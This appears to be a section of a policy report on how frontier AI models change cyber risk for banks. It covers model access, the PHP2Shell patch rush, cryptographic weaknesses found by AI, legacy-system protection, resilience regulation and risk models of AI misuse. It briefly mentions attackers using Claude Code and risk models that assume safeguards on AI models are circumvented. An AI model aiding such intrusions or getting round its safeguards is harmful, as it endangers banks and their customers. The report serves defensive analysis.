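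Companies repaired flaws faster when they owned the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for checking a company's own programs, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to report the flaws to an outside maintainer or wait for a reply. A bank has the same advantage if it owns its core banking system and still has people who can judge a proposed fix, but a bank that rents its core has to wait for the provider to fix it.

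Mythos Preview helped a partner bank, which Anthropic did not name, stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank's usual checks might have caught the fraud anyway, so the case doesn't measure what AI added. But payment checks saved most of the money in the Bangladesh Bank theft, and better checks would protect a bank even if its software still had flaws.

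### Which banks can use the best models

A few large American banks got access to Mythos Preview first. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY soon joined it. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to a source cited by S&P Global (2026). ING, the largest Dutch bank, was working with technology suppliers that did have access.

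OpenAI was quicker to include banks outside the United States. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to British banks and to financial firms in the EU, Japan and Canada. DIGIT lists Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC among the British banks that took it up.

Access to frontier models widened in June. Fifth Third, an American regional bank, was invited to join Project Glasswing, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026). President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to help community banks, the smallest American banks, get security tools that include frontier models. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that the order also created a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are found and patches are distributed. The clearinghouse could keep hundreds of banks from each paying to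 find the same flaw.

Some EU institutions, though not in every member state, also gained access to Anthropic's restricted models before American export controls cut them off. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back a few days before anyone else (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

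As of December, no nationality rule keeps a European bank from using Anthropic's models. Any bank can use Claude Fable 5 with safeguards in place, and the bank's security staff can apply for fewer restrictions. There appears to be no public count of how many small or European banks have done so. The June controls also showed that a government can withdraw access within days.

Cost and staff may now be bigger obstacles than permission. Mythos Preview was several times as expensive as Anthropic's general models, and even CrowdStrike's specialists spent a weekend working out how to use it before they started looking for flaws. Large banks have shared some of their findings with smaller ones, which helps with software they have in common. A small bank that rents its core banking system probably depends more on whether its provider has a good model and uses it.

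Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks that they had to patch quickly whether or not they had access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. This is reasonable for known flaws, since a bank doesn't need an AI model to install an existing patch.

### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the flaws, which soon became known as PHP2Shell, set off a worldwide rush to patch.

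The emergency tested much of what the ESRB had warned about. Attackers reacted as soon as a flaw in very widely used software became public, but Amazon traced the first attempts to exploit it to 17 October, four days before the patches. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP.

A day after the patches came out, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Dozens of experts said much the same (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 26 October attackers had got into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody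 had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

This is a useful check on Anthropic's June results, and defenders did better than those results might suggest. Attackers had a published patch, a huge number of targets and several days, yet they achieved little, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit outside a laboratory. Website owners may also have patched quickly enough or taken vulnerable sites offline. The public evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered, and it covers only the first five days after the patches.

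The attackers may not have used the best models either. Researchers linked some of the attempts to botnets, networks of infected devices that try the same attack on many targets. Those attempts are weak evidence of what a skilled group with a frontier model could do to one bank.

Some banks went offline without losing any data or money. Constantin reports that this happened in Japan, apparently as a precaution, since officials there had seen no successful attack. Customers who couldn't reach their accounts might not have been able to tell the shutdown from an attack. If AI leads to such emergencies every few months, precautions could cost banks more than the attacks they prevent.

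### The switch to new cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They and Britain's NCSC saw no immediate threat to the public. The NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance.

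The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch sooner too.

The weakness is in a mathematical method that many products share, so fixing it isn't like applying an ordinary patch. A bank first has to find everywhere it uses cryptography, including its app, cards, cash machines, links to payment networks and stored records. Changing the method in a modern system may mean installing an update and altering a setting, but in an old system a programmer may have written the method into the code itself.

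The new methods can also cause problems in old systems because their keys and signatures are typically much longer. They may not fit in a fixed-length record designed in 1985, and lengthening the record could affect every program that reads it. The bank also can't finish switching its link to a payment network until the network supports the new method, so both may have to run the old and new methods together for some time.

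Even before this discovery, in the ECB's July letter to large banks, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) wrote that the switch might take longer than other security work but had to start immediately because of progress in quantum computing. AI is now a second reason to start, and it may mean banks have to finish sooner.

The customary 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it would be of little use here, because replacing the cryptography in a large bank could take years. That period suits a flaw that a single vendor can patch. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their methods secret for longer, but other researchers now know that there is something to find. Nobody outside the companies and the agencies they briefed can say how long those researchers will take to find it.

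### When there is no patch

A bank with an end-of-life system usually has to isolate it, watch it more closely or replace it. Buch's letter allows "additional controls" where replacement isn't feasible. It also recommends dividing networks into small segments and checking every user, device and program each time it connects.

Isolation reduces the number of systems that can send anything to the old one. A core that accepts requests from only one piece of connecting software is much harder to reach than one that any office computer can contact. The bank can also filter out requests that might trigger a known flaw before they reach the core, which gives some of the benefit of a patch without changing the old program. But the core still has to accept genuine payments, so isolation would not have stopped the Bangladesh Bank theft.

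Close monitoring can help with that problem. An old core tends to do much the same things every day, so an unusual request may stand out. If modern monitoring software won't run on the old machine, the bank has to watch the traffic going in and out instead. Staff also need to be ready to act on alerts at weekends, because an attack that takes 15 hours could be over before Monday.

Replacing old systems is the lasting solution. Banks can do some of this quickly by switching off systems that few people still use, which removes their flaws without adding a new program to test. But replacing a core takes years, as earlier sections described, and the bank has to protect the old one until the move is complete.

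AI could shorten that work by translating old code into a modern language. More people would understand the new program, and the bank could patch it faster. But AI-written code can contain mistakes that most tests miss, like the payroll error in Legacy-Bench, and it may introduce new security flaws. A bank that uses an outside AI service also has to send it source code, which the ESAs advise firms to keep confidential because a model could search a leaked copy for flaws.

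The usual safeguard is to run both systems on the same transactions and compare the results. If a large number of comparisons show no difference, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of comparisons

If a million transactions are compared and there are no differences, up to about three in a million could still be wrong. For a bank that handles ten million transactions a day, that could mean as many as 30 errors a day. If there are no differences in 100 million comparisons, the upper limit falls to about 0.3 errors a day.

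This calculation assumes that future transactions will resemble the ones in the comparison. A month-long trial in spring would not run the code that handles the end of the year or 29 February. A cautious bank might therefore keep both systems running for a year or more, but it would have to pay for both and defend both.

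## What resilience rules require and what they show about readiness

Many countries already require banks to keep track of their technology, report serious incidents and rehearse recovery from an attack. Much of the resulting evidence shows only that a bank has followed a procedure. The ECB's 2026 review found shortcomings in digital security, supplier management or technology controls at 92% of the 108 large banks it covered, but that figure doesn't show how many of those banks could keep processing wage payments during a serious attack.

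### What DORA requires

Since January 2025, DORA has made the boards of EU banks responsible for technology risk. The law firm Linklaters explains that a bank needs a board-approved framework for assessing and detecting cyber threats and responding to incidents. It must also keep a list of its technology, with the date when supplier support ends for each item, and identify what each service depends on.

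DORA requires banks to assess the risks of all their legacy systems at least once a year, and again before and after connecting them to anything new. But it defines "legacy" more narrowly than most engineers do. A system counts only if it has reached the end of its life, its supplier no longer supports it, or nobody can upgrade or fix it for technical or commercial reasons. A supported mainframe does not count, however old its design, and a COBOL program that few people understand counts only if the bank admits that it cannot fix it. A bank could therefore truthfully report few legacy systems while keeping most of its accounts on forty-year-old code.

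DORA's yearly assessment shows whether a bank knows where its unsupported systems are. This is useful because Equifax was breached partly through not knowing what it was running. However, DORA sets no deadline for replacing unsupported systems.

A bank must send its supervisor a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one about a month later. These deadlines start only when the bank notices the incident, so a bank can overlook an intruder for two months without missing any of them.

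DORA also requires yearly tests of the systems behind critical or important services. Firms that supervisors select, mainly the larger ones, must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is an authorised attack on a firm's live systems, modelled on real attackers. Specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. A separate team then spends at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets, while only a few people at the bank know it is a test. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders review the attack together, and the bank draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses they found.

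The supervisor then issues a certificate confirming that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. The bank receives it whether or not the testers reached their targets, so it is evidence only of compliance. The findings are better evidence of readiness, but they aren't conclusive. If the testers get stuck, the people overseeing the test can give them some access so that they can try the defences further in. The testers may therefore reach a target that real attackers would not have reached. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that the bank is safe. If real attackers would succeed in three attempts out of ten, the bank still has a 70% chance of defeating a single, equally good team of testers.

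At the rate of progress that AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of security task a model can complete would increase about 200-fold in the three years between tests. The ESAs warned in July that even annual penetration tests might not be enough, because attackers can exploit the gaps between them. They suggested more frequent tests for firms at higher risk.

DORA requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and include certain terms in them, such as rights to inspect the supplier. It also gives the three EU authorities direct oversight of suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. The authorities named the first 19 in November 2025, including IBM, which makes mainframes, and FIS, which sells core banking systems. They can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate.

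By the end of July 2026, the ESAs had asked critical suppliers how they were identifying and managing the new AI risks, and had used the answers to plan their 2027 work. Examinations that take account of AI are due that year. Until then, most of what supervisors know about these suppliers' preparations comes from the suppliers themselves.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

British rules require a bank to identify its important business services, those whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each one, the bank must set an "impact tolerance", the longest disruption it considers tolerable, and map the people, processes and technology the service depends on. Since the end of March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in "severe but plausible" circumstances.

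Measuring recovery against a time limit shows more about readiness than a list of controls does, because a bank can miss the limit even when each part of its recovery works. Suppose a bank sets a limit of 24 hours for restoring payments, and an attack corrupts its accounts database. Staff take four hours to discover the problem and decide what to do, ten hours to restore a backup, and 12 hours to check the balances against other records. Payments resume after 26 hours, two hours past the limit. The checks could take longest on an old core banking system, where few people know what the correct results should be.

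The Bank of England has run a threat-led testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. Regulators ask selected firms to take part, and the Bank publishes the common findings without naming the firms. Since January 2025, British law has allowed the Treasury to bring critical suppliers under direct supervision.

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. A group of financial firms and authorities published guidance for firms in June, and Buch listed both documents as references for euro-area banks. The Bank of England also published a report in early July on the risks AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). The statement and guidance don't change the rules, so a British bank's binding duties still come mainly from the resilience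 regime.

American rules are older and more scattered. Federal security guidelines from 2001 require a written security programme and regular tests of the main controls, but let each bank decide how often to test based on its risks. Since 2022, banks have had to report a serious incident to their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has happened. No federal rule matches DORA's requirement for a threat-led test every three years.

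A 1962 law lets American regulators examine companies that provide services to banks, including the core providers that most small American banks depend on. The examiners share their reports with a provider's client banks but not with the public, so outsiders can't use them to judge how well small banks are protected.

Since May, the clearest American action has been President Trump's June order telling agencies to help community banks get better security tools, which adds no new duty for banks. Pape (2026), in *ECB tells banks*, noted in July that the ECB's demand for plans covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and called it a preview of what American regulators might eventually ask for. Some of the largest American banks therefore had to explain their preparations to a European supervisor first.

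An unusual Australian rule could reveal problems with old systems before an attack. A bank must tell the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) about a serious security weakness within ten business days if it does not expect to fix the weakness in good time. An end-of-life system with an important unpatched flaw could require such a report. The reports are confidential, but APRA can use them to count weaknesses as well as break-ins. Since July 2025 Australian banks have also had to set limits on disruption to critical operations, much as British banks do.

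In 2023, APRA published results from the first round of independent assessments against its security standard, which covered about a quarter of the firms it regulates. Common problems included incomplete lists of information and systems, weak checks on suppliers, and response plans that firms did not test regularly. A firm with these problems may not know which systems to restore first.

| | EU | UK | US | Australia |
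|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice of a serious incident | 4 hours after classifying it, and within 24 hours of awareness | Immediately, under a general duty to inform regulators | 36 hours after determining that it happened | 72 hours after awareness |
| Limit on disruption | Recovery times for each function | Impact tolerance for each important service | Guidance for the largest banks | Tolerance for each critical operation |
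| Threat-led tests | At least every three years for selected firms | Selected firms, through CBEST | No fixed federal schedule | Selected firms, through a national scheme |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are hard to compare because they start at different points. A bank that is slow to decide whether an incident is serious could take longer to report it under the American rule, which allows 36 hours, than under the Australian one, which allows 72.

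### The ECB's letter and the banks' plans

In the ECB's letter of 7 July 2026, Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, asked large banks for plans by 31 October. She wanted each plan to set out specific measures, the people responsible for them, resources and dates. She based these requests on DORA, and the letter created no new rules.

The letter also told banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, reviews and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. This could reduce risk sooner than a new plan, because the banks already know about these weaknesses. It also suggests that some banks had left them unresolved for up to two years.

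Buch's short-term tasks included faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, while replacing old and unsupported technology was among the longer-term measures. That order makes sense because replacing a core banking system takes years, but a bank could submit a good plan and still depend on the same old systems in 2030. To judge such a plan, a supervisor would need to know which systems the bank intends to replace, when, and how it will protect them until then.

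To give banks time for this work, the ECB moved the deadline for its annual technology questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, case by case, changes to inspections and to less urgent repairs. The concession is reasonable, but supervisors will receive a full set of comparable data five months later than planned, at a time when they especially need it.

Little is known about the plans. On 9 November, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) reported that supervisors were assessing them to find areas for improvement and would share good practice with the industry, but it gave no results. Even a detailed plan mainly shows what a bank intends to do. A better sign of progress would be how many of the weaknesses open in July had been fixed by, say, the following July, and how many of those fixes supervisors had checked.

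The ECB sent the letter only to the banks it supervises directly. National authorities supervise the smaller ones, and the law firm A&O Shearman expects Germany's BaFin and others to make similar demands, according to its article *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*. If they don't, the smaller banks, which have the fewest security staff, will also have been under the least pressure to prepare.

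### What supervisors have measured

The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test came closest to measuring whether banks could recover from an attack on an old core system. In the scenario, all preventive measures failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond, and required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors.

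The scenario in the ECB's test deliberately left out how attackers would get in. This makes it more useful now, because better AI models may change how often attackers get in but not how long it takes to restore a database. According to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024), the ECB found room for improvement, starting with how banks would keep their business running after a hack. It did not publish a pass rate or individual banks' recovery times.

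The recovery tests at 28 banks are much better evidence than the written answers from the other 81. Someone describing a recovery can easily assume that the backup works, the right people answer the phone and the supplier responds, but a real test can disprove any of these assumptions. But restoring one system on a planned date is still easier than restoring many while an intruder may still have access.

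In Britain, the published CBEST summaries give a better view of how attackers might get in and move around. They have repeatedly reported unpatched or badly configured systems, weak passwords, people with more access than they need, and poor detection of intruders. These findings come from major financial firms, many with large security budgets. The weaknesses are much like the basic ones that the NCSC says current AI-assisted attackers are exploiting, so better basic security would probably protect large banks too.

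The summaries describe common problems but don't report how often testers succeeded. Regulators also choose which firms to test, so the findings may not represent the whole industry. The Bank of England could publish the share of tests in which defenders noticed the testers before they reached their target, without identifying a firm or a weakness. Outsiders could then see whether detection was improving from year to year.

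The ECB's annual review covers more banks but gives less detail on each. The 92% figure, about 99 of the 108 banks, comes from *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026), an Italian report on the results. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of the banks had received poor scores from supervisors.

The 92% includes any bank with a shortcoming in at least one of several areas, so it could include both a bank with an out-of-date supplier contract and one that cannot restore its accounts. Only about nine banks fall outside the group, which also makes the figure nearly useless for telling strong banks from weak ones. The scores are more informative because they reflect how serious a supervisor considers the problems, but they are still judgements of a bank's controls rather than results of an attack.

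After its 2025 review, the ECB told banks to fix weaknesses in cyber resilience and supplier arrangements faster. The 2026 result suggests that they still have much to fix. But supervisors may also have looked harder for problems, since operational resilience and technology were the second of the two main priorities in the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025). According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's programme for those years includes following up known shortcomings, inspecting banks' cybersecurity and carrying out threat-led tests. Supervisors who inspect more will probably find more problems even if banks are improving.

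Reports that European banks are "resilient" can mislead because they often refer mainly to finances. Capital helps a bank survive the losses from an attack, but it doesn't restore a database. The ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable after the same review that found so many technology problems. The European Banking Authority's *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026) attributes banks' resilience to strong capital, liquidity and profits, while warning of growing cyber threats.

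Incident statistics are even harder to interpret as a measure of readiness. The low number of cybersecurity incidents that EU firms reported in 2025 could mean that attackers rarely got in, that banks stopped them early or that nobody noticed. Suppose two banks each have ten serious intrusions, and one notices nine while the other notices two. The second bank will look safer because it reports fewer incidents, even though it is worse at detecting them. To correct for this, supervisors could compare the incidents that banks found themselves with those they first heard about from customers, police or other firms.

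Suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks, according to ECB figures in EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), so better supplier oversight would not affect most incidents. But supplier incidents are more likely to stop payments at many banks, and the percentage counts such a failure the same as an incident at one bank.

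### Do the rules slow urgent fixes?

DORA requires banks to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their systems. Critics say a bank that follows this process carefully could remain exposed for too long now that AI has shortened the time attackers need.

DORA's detailed standards require banks to have procedures for emergency changes and allow them to complete some of the assessment and approval afterwards. The standards don't prescribe ten days of tests or restrict changes to weekends, so DORA's wording alone doesn't explain why a bank would always take three weeks to make a change. Buch encouraged arrangements that allow fast repairs while keeping systems stable, and wanted banks to include these arrangements in supplier contracts.

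Supervisors also have good reason to insist on some control over patching. If banks patched twice as often with the same failure rate, they would have twice as many outages from bad patches. Banks need faster tests and a reliable way to reverse a bad patch, and dropping the rules would not give them either.

The critics have a stronger case on staff time. The people who install urgent patches may also have to answer questionnaires, prepare for inspections and make less urgent repairs. The ECB acknowledged this when it postponed its questionnaire. EconoTimes reported that HSBC paused non-mandatory system changes in early December so that its technology teams could concentrate on security. This suggests that a large bank can lack the capacity to make changes even when it has permission.

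Pausing non-mandatory projects, as HSBC did, could also delay work that would make later patches easier, if a bank counts replacing old systems as non-mandatory. The report does not identify the projects HSBC paused, so we can't tell whether that happened there. A bank that does the same should probably exempt work on end-of-life systems.

Banks could settle much of this argument with records they already keep. For each urgent patch, they could publish the average time spent finding affected systems, testing, waiting for approval and installing. In the invented 23-day example from the previous section, a bank that no longer had to wait for a change window would save seven days and still need 16. If real banks spend most of the patching time on testing or finding affected systems, changing the approval rules would help only a little.

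### What happens when many banks fail together

Most resilience rules require each bank to show that it can recover, so they can miss a problem that appears only when several banks need the same help at once.

Suppose 12 banks each promise to restore payments within two days, and all rely on the same specialist company to rebuild their systems. The company takes two days to rebuild one bank's systems and has enough staff to work on three banks at a time. Each bank could meet its limit if it were attacked alone, so its plan would look sound to a supervisor who reviewed it separately. If an attack hit all 12 together, the first three would recover in two days, but the last three would take eight, and nine of the 12 would miss the limit.

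The ESAs see a related problem inside individual firms. In their July statement, they warned that response and recovery plans often assume that one system fails, or that an attack proceeds in a straight line, and may not work if attackers exploit flaws in several systems at once. They advised firms to test their plans against such attacks and to make sure that backups aren't exposed to the same risks as the main systems. Old and new systems that share a network or a set of passwords could fail together.

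Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, said in late September that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Linklaters notes that the ESRB had warned in June that the weakest institution could affect the whole system. Rules that let small firms do less make sense when each firm mainly endangers itself, but they are harder to defend when a small firm is connected to many others.

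DORA puts critical suppliers under direct oversight because so many firms use the same ones, and it allows authorities to organise joint crisis exercises. Testing several firms against the same attack can reveal risks that no bank could discover by testing only its own recovery time. The Bank of England did this in 2022 with an imaginary attack that corrupted data in retail payments. It concluded that restarting payments by the end of the day could sometimes do more harm than waiting, because bad data might spread to other banks.

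The ECB's comparison of the October plans could provide similar evidence. If supervisors listed every recovery company, data centre and software supplier named in the plans, they could see how many banks expect help from each one. They could then ask each company how many clients it could serve in one week. This would give a rough test of the whole system, and supervisors could publish the totals without naming a bank.

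The criticism therefore applies to much of today's evidence, but less to what the rules allow. Authorities have the power to examine shared suppliers and run joint exercises, but they have published few results from either that consider frontier AI.

Warnings in early December show that some people have become impatient. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The next day, the Greek news site iefimerida (2026) reported that the ESRB saw a danger of a "triple shock" to Europe's financial system, with cyberattacks and AI among the causes.

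Quick measures could include a shared list of contacts, an agreed order for restoring payment services, or a short exercise for banks that use the same supplier. They would be less thorough than a threat-led test, but a bank could complete them in weeks instead of waiting up to three years. Authorities would still need to check that a hurried measure, such as disconnecting a supplier, doesn't cause more disruption than it prevents.

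Poor patching by technology companies is harder for financial supervisors to deal with. Supervisors can tell a bank to install a patch, but not if the software's maker hasn't produced one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of most digital products to handle vulnerabilities properly from December 2027. Until then, a bank's main protection is its contract, and a small bank may have trouble getting better terms from a dominant supplier.

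## Turning the evidence into a measure of risk

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in all 12 attempts, but a bank can't use that score alone to estimate how much more it will lose. Expected losses also depend on how many people attack, how often they try, how often the bank stops them and what each success costs. Several research groups have built models that combine these factors. Their methods are useful, but the results depend heavily on guesses, and none of the models covers old banking systems.

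### Why one score is not enough

A test score shows that an AI model can do certain tasks under certain conditions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes such abilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if anyone can download one and only vetted defenders can use the other. The same model is also more dangerous to a bank that leaves known flaws unfixed for months than to one that fixes them in days.

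A test also becomes less informative once the best models solve nearly all of it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) left Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, out of their calculations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* because the best models solved about 93% of it by July 2026. They also note that models did up to 59% better on AISI's first range when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million. A score reported without its token limit could therefore make a model look much weaker than it would be for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

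A risk model uses test scores as one input among several. Most such models start from some version of this formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

### From test scores to expected losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to measure this risk for cyberattacks. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, led the work. The paper covers nine kinds of attack and ranks attackers from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). The last column shows how expected losses changed when the researchers assumed attackers had the best AI of late 2025.

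| Attacker level | Attack | Target | Expected loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraudulent emails | Rich in money or data | Up, by the most |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rich in money or data | Up |
| 2 | Stealing access to sell to others | Rich in money or data | Up |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Rich in money or data | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware | Small company | Up |
| 3 | Ransomware | Large company | Down |
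| 4 | Sabotage | Small infrastructure site | Up |
| 4 | Sabotage | Large infrastructure site | Up |
| 5 | Espionage | Government, defence or communications | Down |

Banks belong to the group "rich in money or data", along with hospitals, technology companies and commercial premises. The researchers chose attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Because of that last condition, the seven increases out of nine don't show that AI helps with most attacks.

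For each attack, they first estimated the four factors in a world where AI gives attackers almost no help. They based these estimates on past incidents and published statistics, and had a specialist review the results. They calculated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one.

They then translated test scores into changes in each factor. Besides Cybench, they used BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test and, for each task, asked experts what would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. An expert might estimate how many groups would then attempt the attack, or how often they would complete a particular step.

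The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For every figure, each expert gave a best guess, a range, and how confident they were that the range contained the right answer. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again. A single kind of attack required 50 sets of estimates from each person, so the experts covered only ransomware against small companies. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

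Finally, a computer repeatedly drew values at random from the experts' ranges and multiplied them. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses for each attack, with and without AI.

### How the uplift formulas work

Murray and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, whereas earlier sections mostly used a difference. If the chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 2. Their two main formulas are:

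volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

success uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI

They call the second ratio "efficacy uplift". The third ratio, for damage, is the loss per successful attack with AI divided by the loss per successful attack without it. Multiplying the three ratios gives the factor by which expected losses change.

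The numbers in this example are invented. Without AI, 20 groups each attack banks five times a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. That makes 100 attempts, ten successes and an expected loss of $20 million a year. With AI, 30 groups each make eight attempts a year, 15% succeed, and the loss per success stays the same. That makes 240 attempts, 36 successes and an expected loss of $72 million a year.

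Expected losses rise 3.6-fold because there are 2.4 times as many attempts and each is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The increase in attempts alone would add $28 million and the higher success rate alone $10 million, but together they add $52 million. The remaining $14 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

One wrong input can change the answer a great deal:

| Correction to the example | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Added loss |
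|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20m | $72m | 3.6 | $52m |
| 5% of attempts succeed without AI, not 10% | $10m | $72m | 7.2 | $62m |
| 10% of attempts succeed with AI, not 15% | $20m | $48m | 2.4 | $28m |
| Groups with AI make five attempts, not eight | $20m | $45m | 2.25 | $25m |
| Each success costs $6m, not $2m | $60m | $216m | 3.6 | $156m |

A bank deciding how much to spend on security needs to know the added loss, so a reliable ratio isn't enough. Getting the loss per success wrong triples the added loss without changing the ratio. An error in the baseline doubles the ratio but changes the added loss by only a fifth.

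Averages can also hide rare disasters. If one success in 100 cost $500 million instead of $2 million, the average loss per success would rise to about $7 million, and the expected yearly loss with AI would rise to about $250 million. Yet with 36 successes a year, about seven years in ten would have no such disaster. A supervisor might learn more from the chance of at least one disaster in a year, which rises from about 10% without AI to about 30% with it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model extreme losses separately and that decision-makers may prefer such a probability.

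The formula also leaves out limits that attackers share, such as how much stolen money the available launderers can handle.

"Target uplift" means that AI lets attackers who used to choose small victims go after larger, richer or better-defended ones. There is no simple formula for it, so the researchers looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large victims. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware, where the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. For infrastructure, more attackers went after large sites, but successful attacks still increased less there than at small sites. If banks are similar, small ones could see most of the increase in ransomware, but the researchers did not compare banks of different sizes.

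### How far to trust the results

None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all nine attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that attackers would run short of infrastructure or face a greater risk of arrest. Expected losses were even higher when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task in both tests. The best models have since come close to solving every task in Cybench, so the results for late 2025 probably understate what attackers could do a year later.

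The espionage result was the most surprising, because AI reduced the number of attacks as well as the expected loss. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead or slow down a highly skilled team. That is possible, since the experts in Meta's early study did slightly worse with AI. But the Chinese state-backed group that used Claude Code in 2025 seems to have found it useful.

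Part of the drop may come from the way Claude expressed uncertainty. Some baseline estimates had a small chance of very high values, and Claude often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. The researchers calculated averages for quantities such as the number of attackers like this:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline range for the number of attacks runs from 1 to 100, with 10 the most likely value. The average is 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. The modelled number of attacks would fall by more than half, even though the expert's best guess had not changed.

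The researchers could compare simulated and human experts only on ransomware against small companies. When estimating chances of success, the simulated experts differed from the humans by 6% on average. When estimating quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70% lower. Such errors grow when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% too low, their product is about one-eleventh of the correct figure. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

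Eight of the nine results therefore rest on a method that produced much lower estimates than people did in the one case where anyone compared them. The people may have been wrong too. One person's estimate for the case with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they hadn't considered the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for easy and hard tasks.

The model also assumes that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards and that defenders do not improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the model can help people compare risks and see where they disagree.

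### What cybercrime costs already

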